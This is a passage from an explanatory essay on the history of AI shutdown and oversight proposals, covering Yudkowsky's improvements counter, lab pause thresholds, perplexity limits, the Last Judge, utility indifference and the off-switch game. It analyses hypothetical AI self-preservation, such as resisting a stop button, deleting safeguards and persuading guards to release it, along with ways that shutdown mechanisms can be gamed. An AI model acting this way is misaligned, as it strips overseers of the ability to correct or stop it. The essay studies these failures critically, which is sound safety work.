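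However, validation is a weak kind of checking. A programmer who validates 1,000 improvements after an eight-hour day has had about 29 seconds for each. At 10,000 improvements an hour, this falls to about a third of a second, which is too short to read each change. At that speed, validation only means that somebody was watching and saw nothing alarming, and a tired programmer who flips the switch out of habit may not even be watching.

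### What the counter would miss

The counter adds one for every improvement, whether it is an adjusted setting or a much better way to learn. Yudkowsky admitted that it would miss a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements, or one that was over within the first 50,000. He still thought it provided 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, but that was a guess, since nobody knew how many improvements separate a primitive program from a dangerous one.

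The AI might also delete the counter. Its goals include no reason for the counter to exist, so the AI could mistake it for a bug while tidying up its own code. Yudkowsky hoped that a threshold of only 50 normal days' work would stop the AI before it got far enough to rewrite all its code. The programmers could then add an explanation of the counter the next morning, before restarting the AI.

A slightly more mature AI might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours, or that its self-improvement was off, and try to repair the fault. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain point an AI will keep a safeguard only if its own goals give it a reason to.

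### Giving the AI a reason to pause

A Friendly seed AI wants to improve itself because it expects a more capable version of itself to do more good. Yudkowsky wanted to give it a second belief, that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. The AI would compare how much it had changed with how much guidance it had received. If the two got out of step, further growth would lose its value:

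| Unvalidated improvements | Value of further growth |
|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | +1,000 |
| 50,000 to 51,000 | −100 |
| Over 51,000 | −10,000 |

At 50,000, the AI stops any activity whose only purpose is growth and calls its programmers. If it somehow keeps growing past 51,000, it goes into stasis until they arrive. Only further growth loses value, because if past improvements did too, the AI might undo them all and return to infancy.

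Yudkowsky did not derive these values, but a simple sum shows how a small doubt could produce them. Suppose more growth is worth 1,000 if it goes well and costs a million if it makes the AI unFriendly. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected value is

1,000 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000,000 × *q*

This is about −100 when *q* is 0.11% and about −10,000 when *q* is 1.1%. An AI that cares enough about avoiding a bad outcome therefore doesn't need much doubt about itself to stop.

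The mild penalty of −100 still allows useful repairs. If fixing a fault is worth 500 to the AI and also makes it slightly more capable, the total is +400 and the AI can go ahead. Past 51,000, the total for the same repair would be −9,500.

Yudkowsky thought an inventive AI that understood the purpose of the pause might also notice improvements building up in obscure parts of its code, where the counter doesn't register them, and tell the programmers.

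He thought this version might work only for AIs that didn't need it, because an AI wise enough to work out for itself why it should pause would probably have a goal system good enough to survive a fast takeoff. But he argued that an AI needs less wisdom to accept a request to pause than to think of pausing on its own. It only has to believe that it makes mistakes and to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about the right goal, as in external reference semantics.

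This is a good answer for an AI that has those beliefs and already wants to be Friendly. An AI with other goals would see the pause only as a drawback. The second version works best if the programmers have largely succeeded in giving the AI good goals. The plain counter could also stop a primitive program with bad goals.

### The Bayesian Boundary

A pause for guidance is useful only while the programmers can still tell the AI something it doesn't know. Yudkowsky used "Bayesian Boundary" to mean the point at which the AI can anticipate everything they might say. To reach it, he thought, the AI would only need to keep track of the few hundred or few thousand interacting parts in a high-level description of a human mind.

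In the earlier example of external reference semantics, a programmer's objection lowered the AI's confidence in a plan from 90% to 0.1%. An AI past the boundary would have predicted the objection, so its confidence would already be 0.1% before anybody spoke. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI should do whatever its programmers would have told it to do for valid reasons. It has nothing to gain by waiting for them if it predicts them correctly, but if it predicts them wrongly, it will still decide not to ask, even though asking would have revealed the mistake.

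A young AI might wrongly think it had crossed the boundary. Yudkowsky considered this no more likely than the opposite mistake, because an AI would not share the human tendency to overestimate oneself. He also wanted to teach it to wait until it was sure, and to treat its guesses about its programmers as too uncertain to replace the programmers themselves. But overestimating itself is the more serious mistake, because the AI then stops asking questions instead of just asking an unnecessary one. Today's models also learn from human writing, so they may well have picked up some of our overconfidence.

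### How long a pause could last

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. But he thought a permanent delay was probably impossible to justify in any sound system of goals. He thought the same of a series of short delays if the AI decided they were only an excuse for "loss of nerve".

This is a large concession, because it lets the AI decide when its programmers have had enough time. Controlled ascent helps programmers who expect to finish their work, but it does little for those who conclude that they can't. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule Yudkowsky adopted in late 2002, not to proceed until he knew it was safe, which requires a pause to last however long that takes.

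Yudkowsky expected the public's reaction to limit the time available too. If news of a takeoff got out, it might start a worldwide panic. He therefore thought a project in the middle of a takeoff should call SIAI's Friendship Evangelist, an adviser the institute hoped to hire, who would be free to sign non-disclosure agreements. The Evangelist was not to tell anyone else, including Yudkowsky. This secrecy might prevent a panic, but it would leave a handful of people to judge whether the AI was safe, with nobody outside to notice their mistakes.

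Waiting also gives rivals time to create an unFriendly AI, a danger that Yudkowsky acknowledged. If a project's nearest rival is six months behind and less careful, a six-month pause lets that rival catch up.

### Growing slowly and in company

Ben Goertzel had attacked SIAI's "Scary Idea", but he later recommended something similar. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that nobody could guarantee Friendliness and looked for ways to improve the odds. Their fourth suggestion is that the early stages of recursive self-improvement should be relatively slow and closely involve people.

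They mainly wanted to avoid self-improvement in isolation, and didn't propose a counter or a threshold. They reasoned that an AI that interacts with people and other AIs while it changes itself is "presumably" less likely to veer off in an unpredictable direction, so developers should give it a strong built-in motivation to consult both. People would then be involved throughout, instead of having to work out what had happened after 50,000 changes.

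The argument depends heavily on the assumption behind the word "presumably", and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that nobody had ever experimented with this kind of self-improvement. Contact with people also doesn't guarantee that the people will influence the machine rather than the reverse. Vinge's confined machine had plenty of contact with its guards, and he expected it to talk its way out.

Goertzel and Pitt accepted that consulting people might slow the AI down. The slowdown could be very large. If a round of improvement takes an hour and the consultation takes a day, the project moves at one twenty-fifth the speed of a rival that consults no one. Their ninth suggestion was to develop advanced AI sooner rather than later, before people who care less about ethics have the technical means to rush ahead by brute force. The two suggestions are compatible only if the careful project starts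 early enough to stay ahead despite the delay.

### The thresholds AI companies have set

Today's companies use each model to help with the research that leads to the next one. Their safety policies therefore set thresholds for how much AI automates or speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 each had two:

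| | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI makes progress dramatically faster, roughly two years' worth in one at the average rate of 2018–2024 |
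| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds account for the quality of improvements, which the counter ignored, but they are reached much later. If OpenAI waited until its models had improved at five times the 2024 speed for "several months", and took that to mean four, it would already have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. Looking for a superhuman AI researcher might give an earlier warning, but that depends on judgment, and people can misjudge how much AI is helping them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

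OpenAI promised to halt further development at its second threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the other thresholds mostly required better security or a written argument that the risk was acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, partly because its competitors would have carried on.

### Could perplexity set the limits?

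In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI companies could share. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Suppose the model gives a probability *p* to the fragment of text that actually comes next. Its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and if its average loss is *L*, then

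perplexity = *eᴸ*

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures this on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the perplexities follow from the formula:

| | Loss | Perplexity |
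|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a particular milestone. This is close to controlled ascent, except that the companies do the pausing and the AI doesn't have to agree.

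OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, soon made a similar proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each step up. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So a leading company can pause, at least for a time, even when it expects to fall behind its competitors.

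The limits might arrive quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, and researchers would have only that long to reach the next monitoring milestone before they held up the company's progress.

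These rates come from only 13 models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden change might be an artefact of the measurement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company rewards a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of ability:

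| | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

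Kaplan also objected that a company could change its score by adjusting its training or the format of the test. And if companies couldn't go further with pretraining, he said, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. Pachocki's proposal partly meets the first of these objections, because he didn't want to rely on loss alone. It is less clear how he would stop companies from moving to reinforcement learning, unless the other measurements also set firm limits.

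A limit on perplexity does have an advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could therefore train a much better model without exceeding a limit on computing power, but the model would probably have lower perplexity.

Deciding where to put the limits is harder. Yudkowsky observed, in a remark that Mowshowitz also quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. The improvements counter had the same problem, because 50,000 was a round number and nobody knew what a program would be able to do after that many improvements.

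Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, which oaoage lists as general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the purpose of Yudkowsky's counter. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could also help measure perplexity, because each company currently tests its models on its own private code, and only the slopes of the curves are comparable. To set a common limit, the companies would need a common test, which they would all have to keep out of their training data.

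## The human operator and the stop button

Controlled ascent needs people to check the AI's improvements and to come when it calls them. Many have hoped for a simpler safeguard, which is to switch a dangerous machine off. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than people do, people might keep them in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He didn't explain how anyone would identify those moments. In another lecture from about the same time, he expected machines to take control eventually.

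In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a reason to doubt that people would intervene at the right moments. A machine can escape its operators' control just by being faster than they are, even if it is no more intelligent. They may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished, so their criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant". For example, a machine might plan a war by playing a war game. If the scoring doesn't match what the country really wants, the machine may choose a plan that wins on points but loses the country. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be quite sure they have given it the right purpose, which is very close to SIAI's rule of forty years later.

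### What a useful stop button needs

A stop button helps only if four conditions hold:

- The operator notices the problem in time.
- The operator judges correctly whether to stop the system.
- The signal reaches every running copy.
- The system doesn't resist.

Even unintelligent software can fail to meet the first two. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital began using new trading software, but its staff had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The eighth ran old code that kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse. Knight lost over $460 million in 45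 minutes.

Judging correctly is hard even with plenty of time. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion. The operator should then stop the system whenever the chance of disaster is above one in 1,000. Close to that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 stops are unnecessary. Those stops cost $999 million and the other one prevents a $1 billion disaster, so the policy roughly breaks even. But an employer would probably replace the operator after far fewer than 1,000 stops.

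The Morris worm shows how a program that copies itself can become hard to stop. When its author realised that it was spreading much too fast, a friend anonymously sent out instructions for stopping it. By then the worm had clogged the network, which nobody had designed it to do, so the instructions got through too late to help.

EURISKO, a self-revising program from the early 1980s, shows that software can threaten a safeguard without any wish to survive. Lenat struggled to keep the program's rules from cheating, because they could rewrite any code, including the safeguards he added. His solution was to put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't change it. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not for one that had to understand and improve its whole design. A capable AI might also manipulate the operator instead of tampering with the button,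 as Yudkowsky tried to show in his AI-box experiments, in which he played a confined AI that persuaded a human to let it out.

### The adversarial attitude

*Creating Friendly AI* doesn't offer a button that meets all four conditions. As a precaution, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could restrain an AI by force, so a design had to work without restraint.

Yudkowsky also thought much of the talk about controlling AIs came from what he called the "adversarial attitude". Humans evolved among rivals who resented orders and sometimes betrayed them, so they picture an AI as a slave who may rebel or an ally who may change sides. They then add layers of safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. He wanted programmers to work on the earlier problem of why it would go wrong at all. He wrote that anyone who started thinking in terms of "controlling" the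 AI should lose their "Friendship programmer's license".

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason. If programmers force an AI to obey a rule that conflicts with its other goals, they need an inhibition to keep it from removing the rule, another to protect that inhibition, and more each time it thinks of a new way around the rule. Every increase in its intelligence becomes a threat, and the programmers start to prefer a stupid AI. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

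Under causal validity semantics, a self-modifying AI treats each line of its code as evidence of what its programmers thought it should do, so it would not keep a shutdown routine merely because somebody had written one. Yudkowsky's example is a craving for ice cream. Putting the craving in the source code would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would work equally well. Likewise, a shutdown routine will last only if the AI would accept the argument for having one.

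This reasoning is a better fit for the AI that Yudkowsky wanted to build than for AIs in general. An AI that can't yet read or change its own code can't remove what its programmers put there.

### Unity of will

Yudkowsky wanted the AI and its programmers to reach the same decisions about safeguards, which he called "unity of will". He thought selfishness was the usual obstacle to this among humans. If John tells Sally that his philosophy is "Look out for John", she takes it as advice to look out for Sally. They will probably also disagree about which of them needs watching. But if they have to decide how much to trust a third person, they can look at the same evidence and reach much the same answer.

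An AI without evolved selfishness could judge itself as it would judge another AI. If programmers asked a young AI about another AI of similar design, it would presumably point out that the design was new and untested and recommend safeguards. Its own design is just as new, so it should recommend the same safeguards for itself.

A Friendly AI could accept a safeguard that limits its power. Suppose a stop button does one unit of harm by interrupting the AI's useful work, but prevents 1,000 units of harm if the AI has become unFriendly. The AI should want the button if it thinks the chance that it has become unFriendly is above about 0.1%.

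Yudkowsky expected the AI and its programmers to disagree sometimes. He thought the AI would give way on small matters because it valued cooperation, and would leave factual disputes open until there was more evidence. If a young AI thought its programmers were about to make a terrible mistake, it should complain as much as possible and then normally follow their decision. He found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that such an AI would spot and well-meaning programmers would ignore. That was probably too generous to programmers, since well-meaning staff at Knight Capital ignored 97 emails.

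### Safeguards the AI would help to build

The book develops one cooperative safeguard in detail, a rule that the AI must never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. They can correct the AI only if the information on their screens is accurate. A Friendly AI wants to be corrected, so it has a reason to keep that information accurate. If it understood this well enough, it would restore the safeguard after somebody accidentally deleted it.

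Yudkowsky thought it might be Friendly for an AI to hide something if a programmer were about to damage its goals by mistake, but he still wanted the AI to help build a safeguard that would prevent *all* hiding. Suppose that a future version of the AI decides to hide something on 100 occasions. In 95 of them the AI has gone wrong, and in the other five its programmers have. The future version thinks it is right every time, so a safeguard that allowed hiding whenever the AI thought it was justified would never stop it. The present version can foresee this and do better by blocking all 100.

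His example was a "poor man's flight recorder", which writes a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. If the AI started to plan a deception, the recorder would record the plan before the AI could carry it out. The argument also applies to a stop button, because an AI that has gone wrong may be just as sure as a Friendly one that it should keep running.

Yudkowsky even allowed a shutdown mechanism that the AI didn't know about, such as the emergency routine behind the improvements counter. He required that the AI, if it later found the mechanism, could agree that it had been warranted. The AI would have to accept that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need a backup, and that the backup worked better if it was secret. If it thought the programmers had been wrong about this, it would at least have to consider it an honest mistake.

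A Friendly AI will keep the stop button, but people want the button in case the AI isn't Friendly. Relying on the AI's goals to preserve it therefore seems to trust the goals that are in doubt. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that had gone wrong probably wouldn't care about such rules, and that one Friendly enough to follow them might not need them.

Yudkowsky's answer was that a Friendly AI can help its programmers early on to build a recorder or a switch that a later, unFriendly version can't defeat. The safeguard then depends on the AI's goals only during construction. This is a good answer if the goals go wrong later, but if they were wrong from the start, the AI might help build a safeguard with a weakness it can use later. The safeguard also has to hold against a version of the AI that may be far more capable than the one that helped design it, and Yudkowsky had told designers not to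 count on restraining such an AI.

A plain switch and a cooperative safeguard are therefore both of little use against a strong AI whose goals were bad from the start, which is why Yudkowsky put most of his effort into the goals.

### The Last Judge

A person might also say no before the AI acts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his 2004 plan for an AI that acts on humanity's predicted wishes, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the procedure worked as designed but harmed people. As one precaution, the programmers would appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would "peek at the outcome and return one bit of information, 1 or 0".

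The judge would see the outcome the AI predicted, and a veto would apply to the entire plan and shut the AI down. If the judge approved, the programmers could set the AI going irrevocably, and from then on they would have no special say in what it did.

Judging the plan before it takes effect meets two of the conditions for a useful stop button. The judge doesn't have to keep up with a fast machine, and there shouldn't yet be any copies of it to stop. But the judge still has to decide correctly, and the AI still has to cooperate by giving an honest forecast. An AI with bad goals could forecast a pleasant future and then bring about a different one.

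Yudkowsky worried mostly about the judge's decision. He was sure that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. If Americans in 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, he thought, interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether to end slavery if it led to this. A judge who rejected everything shocking would therefore also reject moral progress.

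He also described a case he found difficult. An infant's mind contains no plan to become a human adult. An AI that followed each infant's own wishes too literally might turn infants into something else, and the judge would see weeping parents alongside wise-sounding philosophical arguments that this was right. Yudkowsky didn't expect that to happen, but he didn't think he could make ten such predictions and be right every time.

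### Why only yes or no

Yudkowsky ruled out letting the judge send the plan back with corrections: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thought programmers who adjusted the outcome would be taking over the world, even if they meant well, whereas anybody is entitled to refuse to take part. When a correspondent worried that the majority might use the AI to coerce a minority, he declined to write a bill of rights into it because, he said, if he tried to list ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would offer was a Last Judge with an off switch.

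A judge who can use the stop button repeatedly gains some power to steer the outcome. Programmers who may try three versions of the plan and keep the one they like can choose among three futures, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. Sixteen versions would give them four bits. Yudkowsky was willing to allow about three attempts and thought that a team that needed more was incompetent.

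He believed that a "no" from the judge would leave humanity no worse off, but this is true only if nobody else is about to start something worse. If a careless rival is a month behind, the judge has to compare the plan with whatever the rival would do, and probably knows much less about that.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure the plan needed a Last Judge. He hoped a finished theory of Friendly AI would show which checks were necessary, and he warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely.

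### Adding a second veto

In an online discussion in 2010, Yudkowsky said he also looked favourably on giving SIAI's donors a veto, which could be used once and would give them no detailed control. Rather than hold a vote, the AI would work out what the donors would jointly want if they knew more. It might weight each donor by the share of income they had given, so somebody who gave a tenth of a small salary would count as much as somebody who gave a tenth of a large one. Another participant asked whether this weighting would encourage people to lower their incomes.

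A second veto blocks more bad plans, but also more good ones. Suppose each judge blocks 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If they decide independently, together they miss only 1% of the bad plans but block 19% of the good ones. They probably wouldn't be independent, because the same AI would supply the forecast for one judge and work out the other's wishes.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that he would have to change the plan so that the AI didn't try to sneak just past the veto. If an AI searches a huge number of plans for one that a judge will accept, it may find one whose faults the judge can't see. The judge's approval therefore becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good as the AI gets better at searching.

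*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a veto doesn't make it less urgent to work out what goal the AI should have. The judge in that essay is an improved version of a real person, produced by some procedure, which makes it closer to the donors' veto than to the ordinary person of 2004.

In its main example, programmers want to know what a man called Steve would decide if he understood everything, but their procedure rests on a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. It produces a very intelligent being based on Steve's neurons that isn't really a version of Steve. This being knows it doesn't come from a human and feels it has no right to interfere with human plans, so it approves a terrible one. Steve wouldn't object because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan. The AI won't object either, since it is pursuing the goal its programmers gave it.

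The example is far-fetched, but its point is reasonable. If programmers use similar methods to define the AI's goal and to create its judge, the same error may spoil both. An ordinary human judge avoids this problem but may not understand the plan.

The essay's simpler scenarios apply to any judge. Reckless people might remove the veto because they are sure their goal is right. Sensible people might switch it off after it blocks several plans, because they think it is faulty and fear that a rival will launch first. A working veto could even help a team reach a bad goal by catching technical failures that would otherwise stop them.

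None of this is a reason to do without a judge, and the essay doesn't claim otherwise. It compares the veto to a seat belt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. A judge can catch some mistakes in choosing a goal, but somebody still has to propose a goal worth approving.

### A person who can always stop the system

The Last Judge's power ends when the AI starts. The users of an AI system may want someone to be able to stop it at any time while it runs.

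This needn't reflect the adversarial attitude, even though it treats the AI as a possible traitor. An honest treasurer has good reasons to want two signatures on every large cheque, because the rule catches the treasurer's own mistakes and protects the organisation from a dishonest successor. Yudkowsky hoped a young AI would think about its safeguards in roughly the same way.

Yudkowsky was planning for a superintelligence that would shape humanity's future, and he thought that anyone who kept control of it would have far too much power. That concern doesn't apply to a company that uses an AI agent to process invoices. A permanent right to stop the agent is useful and has few drawbacks, at least until so much depends on the agent that nobody dares to stop it, as the NASA team feared in 1980.

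An operator who has the right to stop the system may still notice a problem too late or misjudge it. Stopping in the middle of a task may also be risky. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. If the operator stops it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has finished writing the new ones, the company may lose records. The agent should therefore work in steps that somebody can undo, and the operator needs to know which step it has reached.

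## Whether a goal-directed machine would let itself be stopped

An operator's right to stop a machine gives little protection if the machine has a reason to prevent it. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how such a reason could arise in a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee won't arrive, so the robot has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press the switch. By disabling it first, the robot raises its chance of success from 90% to nearly 100%, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

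Omohundro had argued much the same about his chess robot. Russell extended the claim to "more or less any definite objective", including curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Researchers have since asked how many exceptions there are, and whether people could deliberately build a machine that is one.

### A machine that wants to be off

A machine whose goal is to shut down has no reason to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making this an AI's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. Its builders make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. Just outside the inner sandbox, they put a stop button that the AI can press.

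The builders then try to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI escape the inner sandbox. For example, they might set up a website that shuts the AI down after a single visit. An AI that had gained free access to the web, or could persuade a person to open pages for it, would use that ability to visit the site. A weaker AI couldn't reach the site, so it would keep working.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous AI, provided that four conditions hold:

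- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
- Developers build and test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI goes straight to the button and presses it.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is short. Developers would build an AI that switches itself off, and would give up, before they built a dangerous one. Conitzer calls the proof's conditions "rather strong". A hard takeoff could skip this intermediate AI. Developers whose AI keeps switching itself off will also be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

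Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already defended a similar idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They discuss the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by doing something alarming. They don't think the worry is very serious, and they point out that an AI with access to its own button will press it. In Conitzer's design, however, the AIs that do useful work can't reach the button.

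### How far the coffee argument reaches

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems suggesting that few goals would lead an AI to accept being switched off. Suppose an AI can either switch itself off or move to one of nine other situations and stay there. If its goal assigned values to the ten outcomes at random, switching off would be the best outcome only one time in ten. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made a related argument about AIs that face a situation unlike any in their training. They assumed that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training.

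Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake even if they have never seen one, and today's AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects more generally to Turner's theorems on the grounds that knowing what most possible goals would favour doesn't tell us much about how a particular agent will behave.

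Thorstad also thinks the coffee robot is too simple an example. A real AI may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop is also evidence that somebody has noticed a problem.

These are good objections to the claim that AIs will probably resist shutdown when it matters most. But a developer deciding whether to start a system needs a reason to believe it will stop, and flaws in the argument that it will resist don't provide one.

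### What a stop button would have to do

In 2015 Yudkowsky and three other researchers tried to design an AI that would have no reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them
- repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them
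- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other AIs.

This is close to the cooperative safeguards of 2001, but the authors wanted to describe mathematically an agent that would behave this way. They didn't want to start with an AI that had a reason to deceive people and then penalise deception, because the AI would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty didn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

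The starting case is an AI with a single stop button. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent people from pressing it nor cause them to. Any AI it builds should obey the button too. Apart from that, the original AI should do its normal work.

The obvious method is to reward the AI for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the second reward. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. For one point's worth of effort, the AI can make sure that they don't, or that they do:

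| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **9** | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |

If the reward for being shut down is small, the AI protects itself from the button, and if it is large, the AI tries to get people to press it. Frightening them might work. The AI leaves the button alone only if the rewards for shutdown and for its work are nearly equal, and they won't stay equal for long. If luck makes its work worth 50 points, for example, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

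### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore suggested keeping the AI's rewards equal whether or not the explosion happened, so that it would not care about the outcome.

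In the 2015 version, *U*ₙ is the value of the AI's normal work and *U*ₛ is the value of shutting down properly. The AI maximises

- *U*ₙ, if nobody presses the button
- *U*ₛ + *f*, if somebody does

where the correction is

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

E is the expected value, and the AI calculates *f* separately for each action it might take. In the table, *f* adds 8 to the reward of 2 and subtracts 10 from the reward of 20, so both become 10. If the work became worth 50, the corrected reward would also rise to 50. The AI therefore won't give up anything just to change the chance that somebody presses the button. If somebody presses it, the AI shuts down, because *f* is then fixed and only *U*ₛ can still vary.

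Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this correction. One is that the AI may try to "manage the news". In one example, a coin is worth 10 points to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI just watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth the same, so the AI expects 10 points either way. It will therefore build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. A more powerful AI might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

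The other fault is worse for a seed AI. Before anyone presses the button, the AI acts exactly as if nobody ever will. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend even a second's extra work on making the machinery obey the button, because it gives no weight to the case in which the button is pressed. It has just as little reason to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites itself, so after a million changes the button might work only by luck.

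Even with a perfect formula, the programmers would still have to define what counts as shutting down. An AI that immediately stops controlling a crane may endanger people nearby, but one that first dismantles everything it has built may need to run for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2016) took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. They wanted to give the robot a reason to want its off switch to work. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics was an early, informal version of this idea.

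The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch it off.

A perfectly rational human who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops the robot if *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(*U*, 0) in every case. This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

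E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

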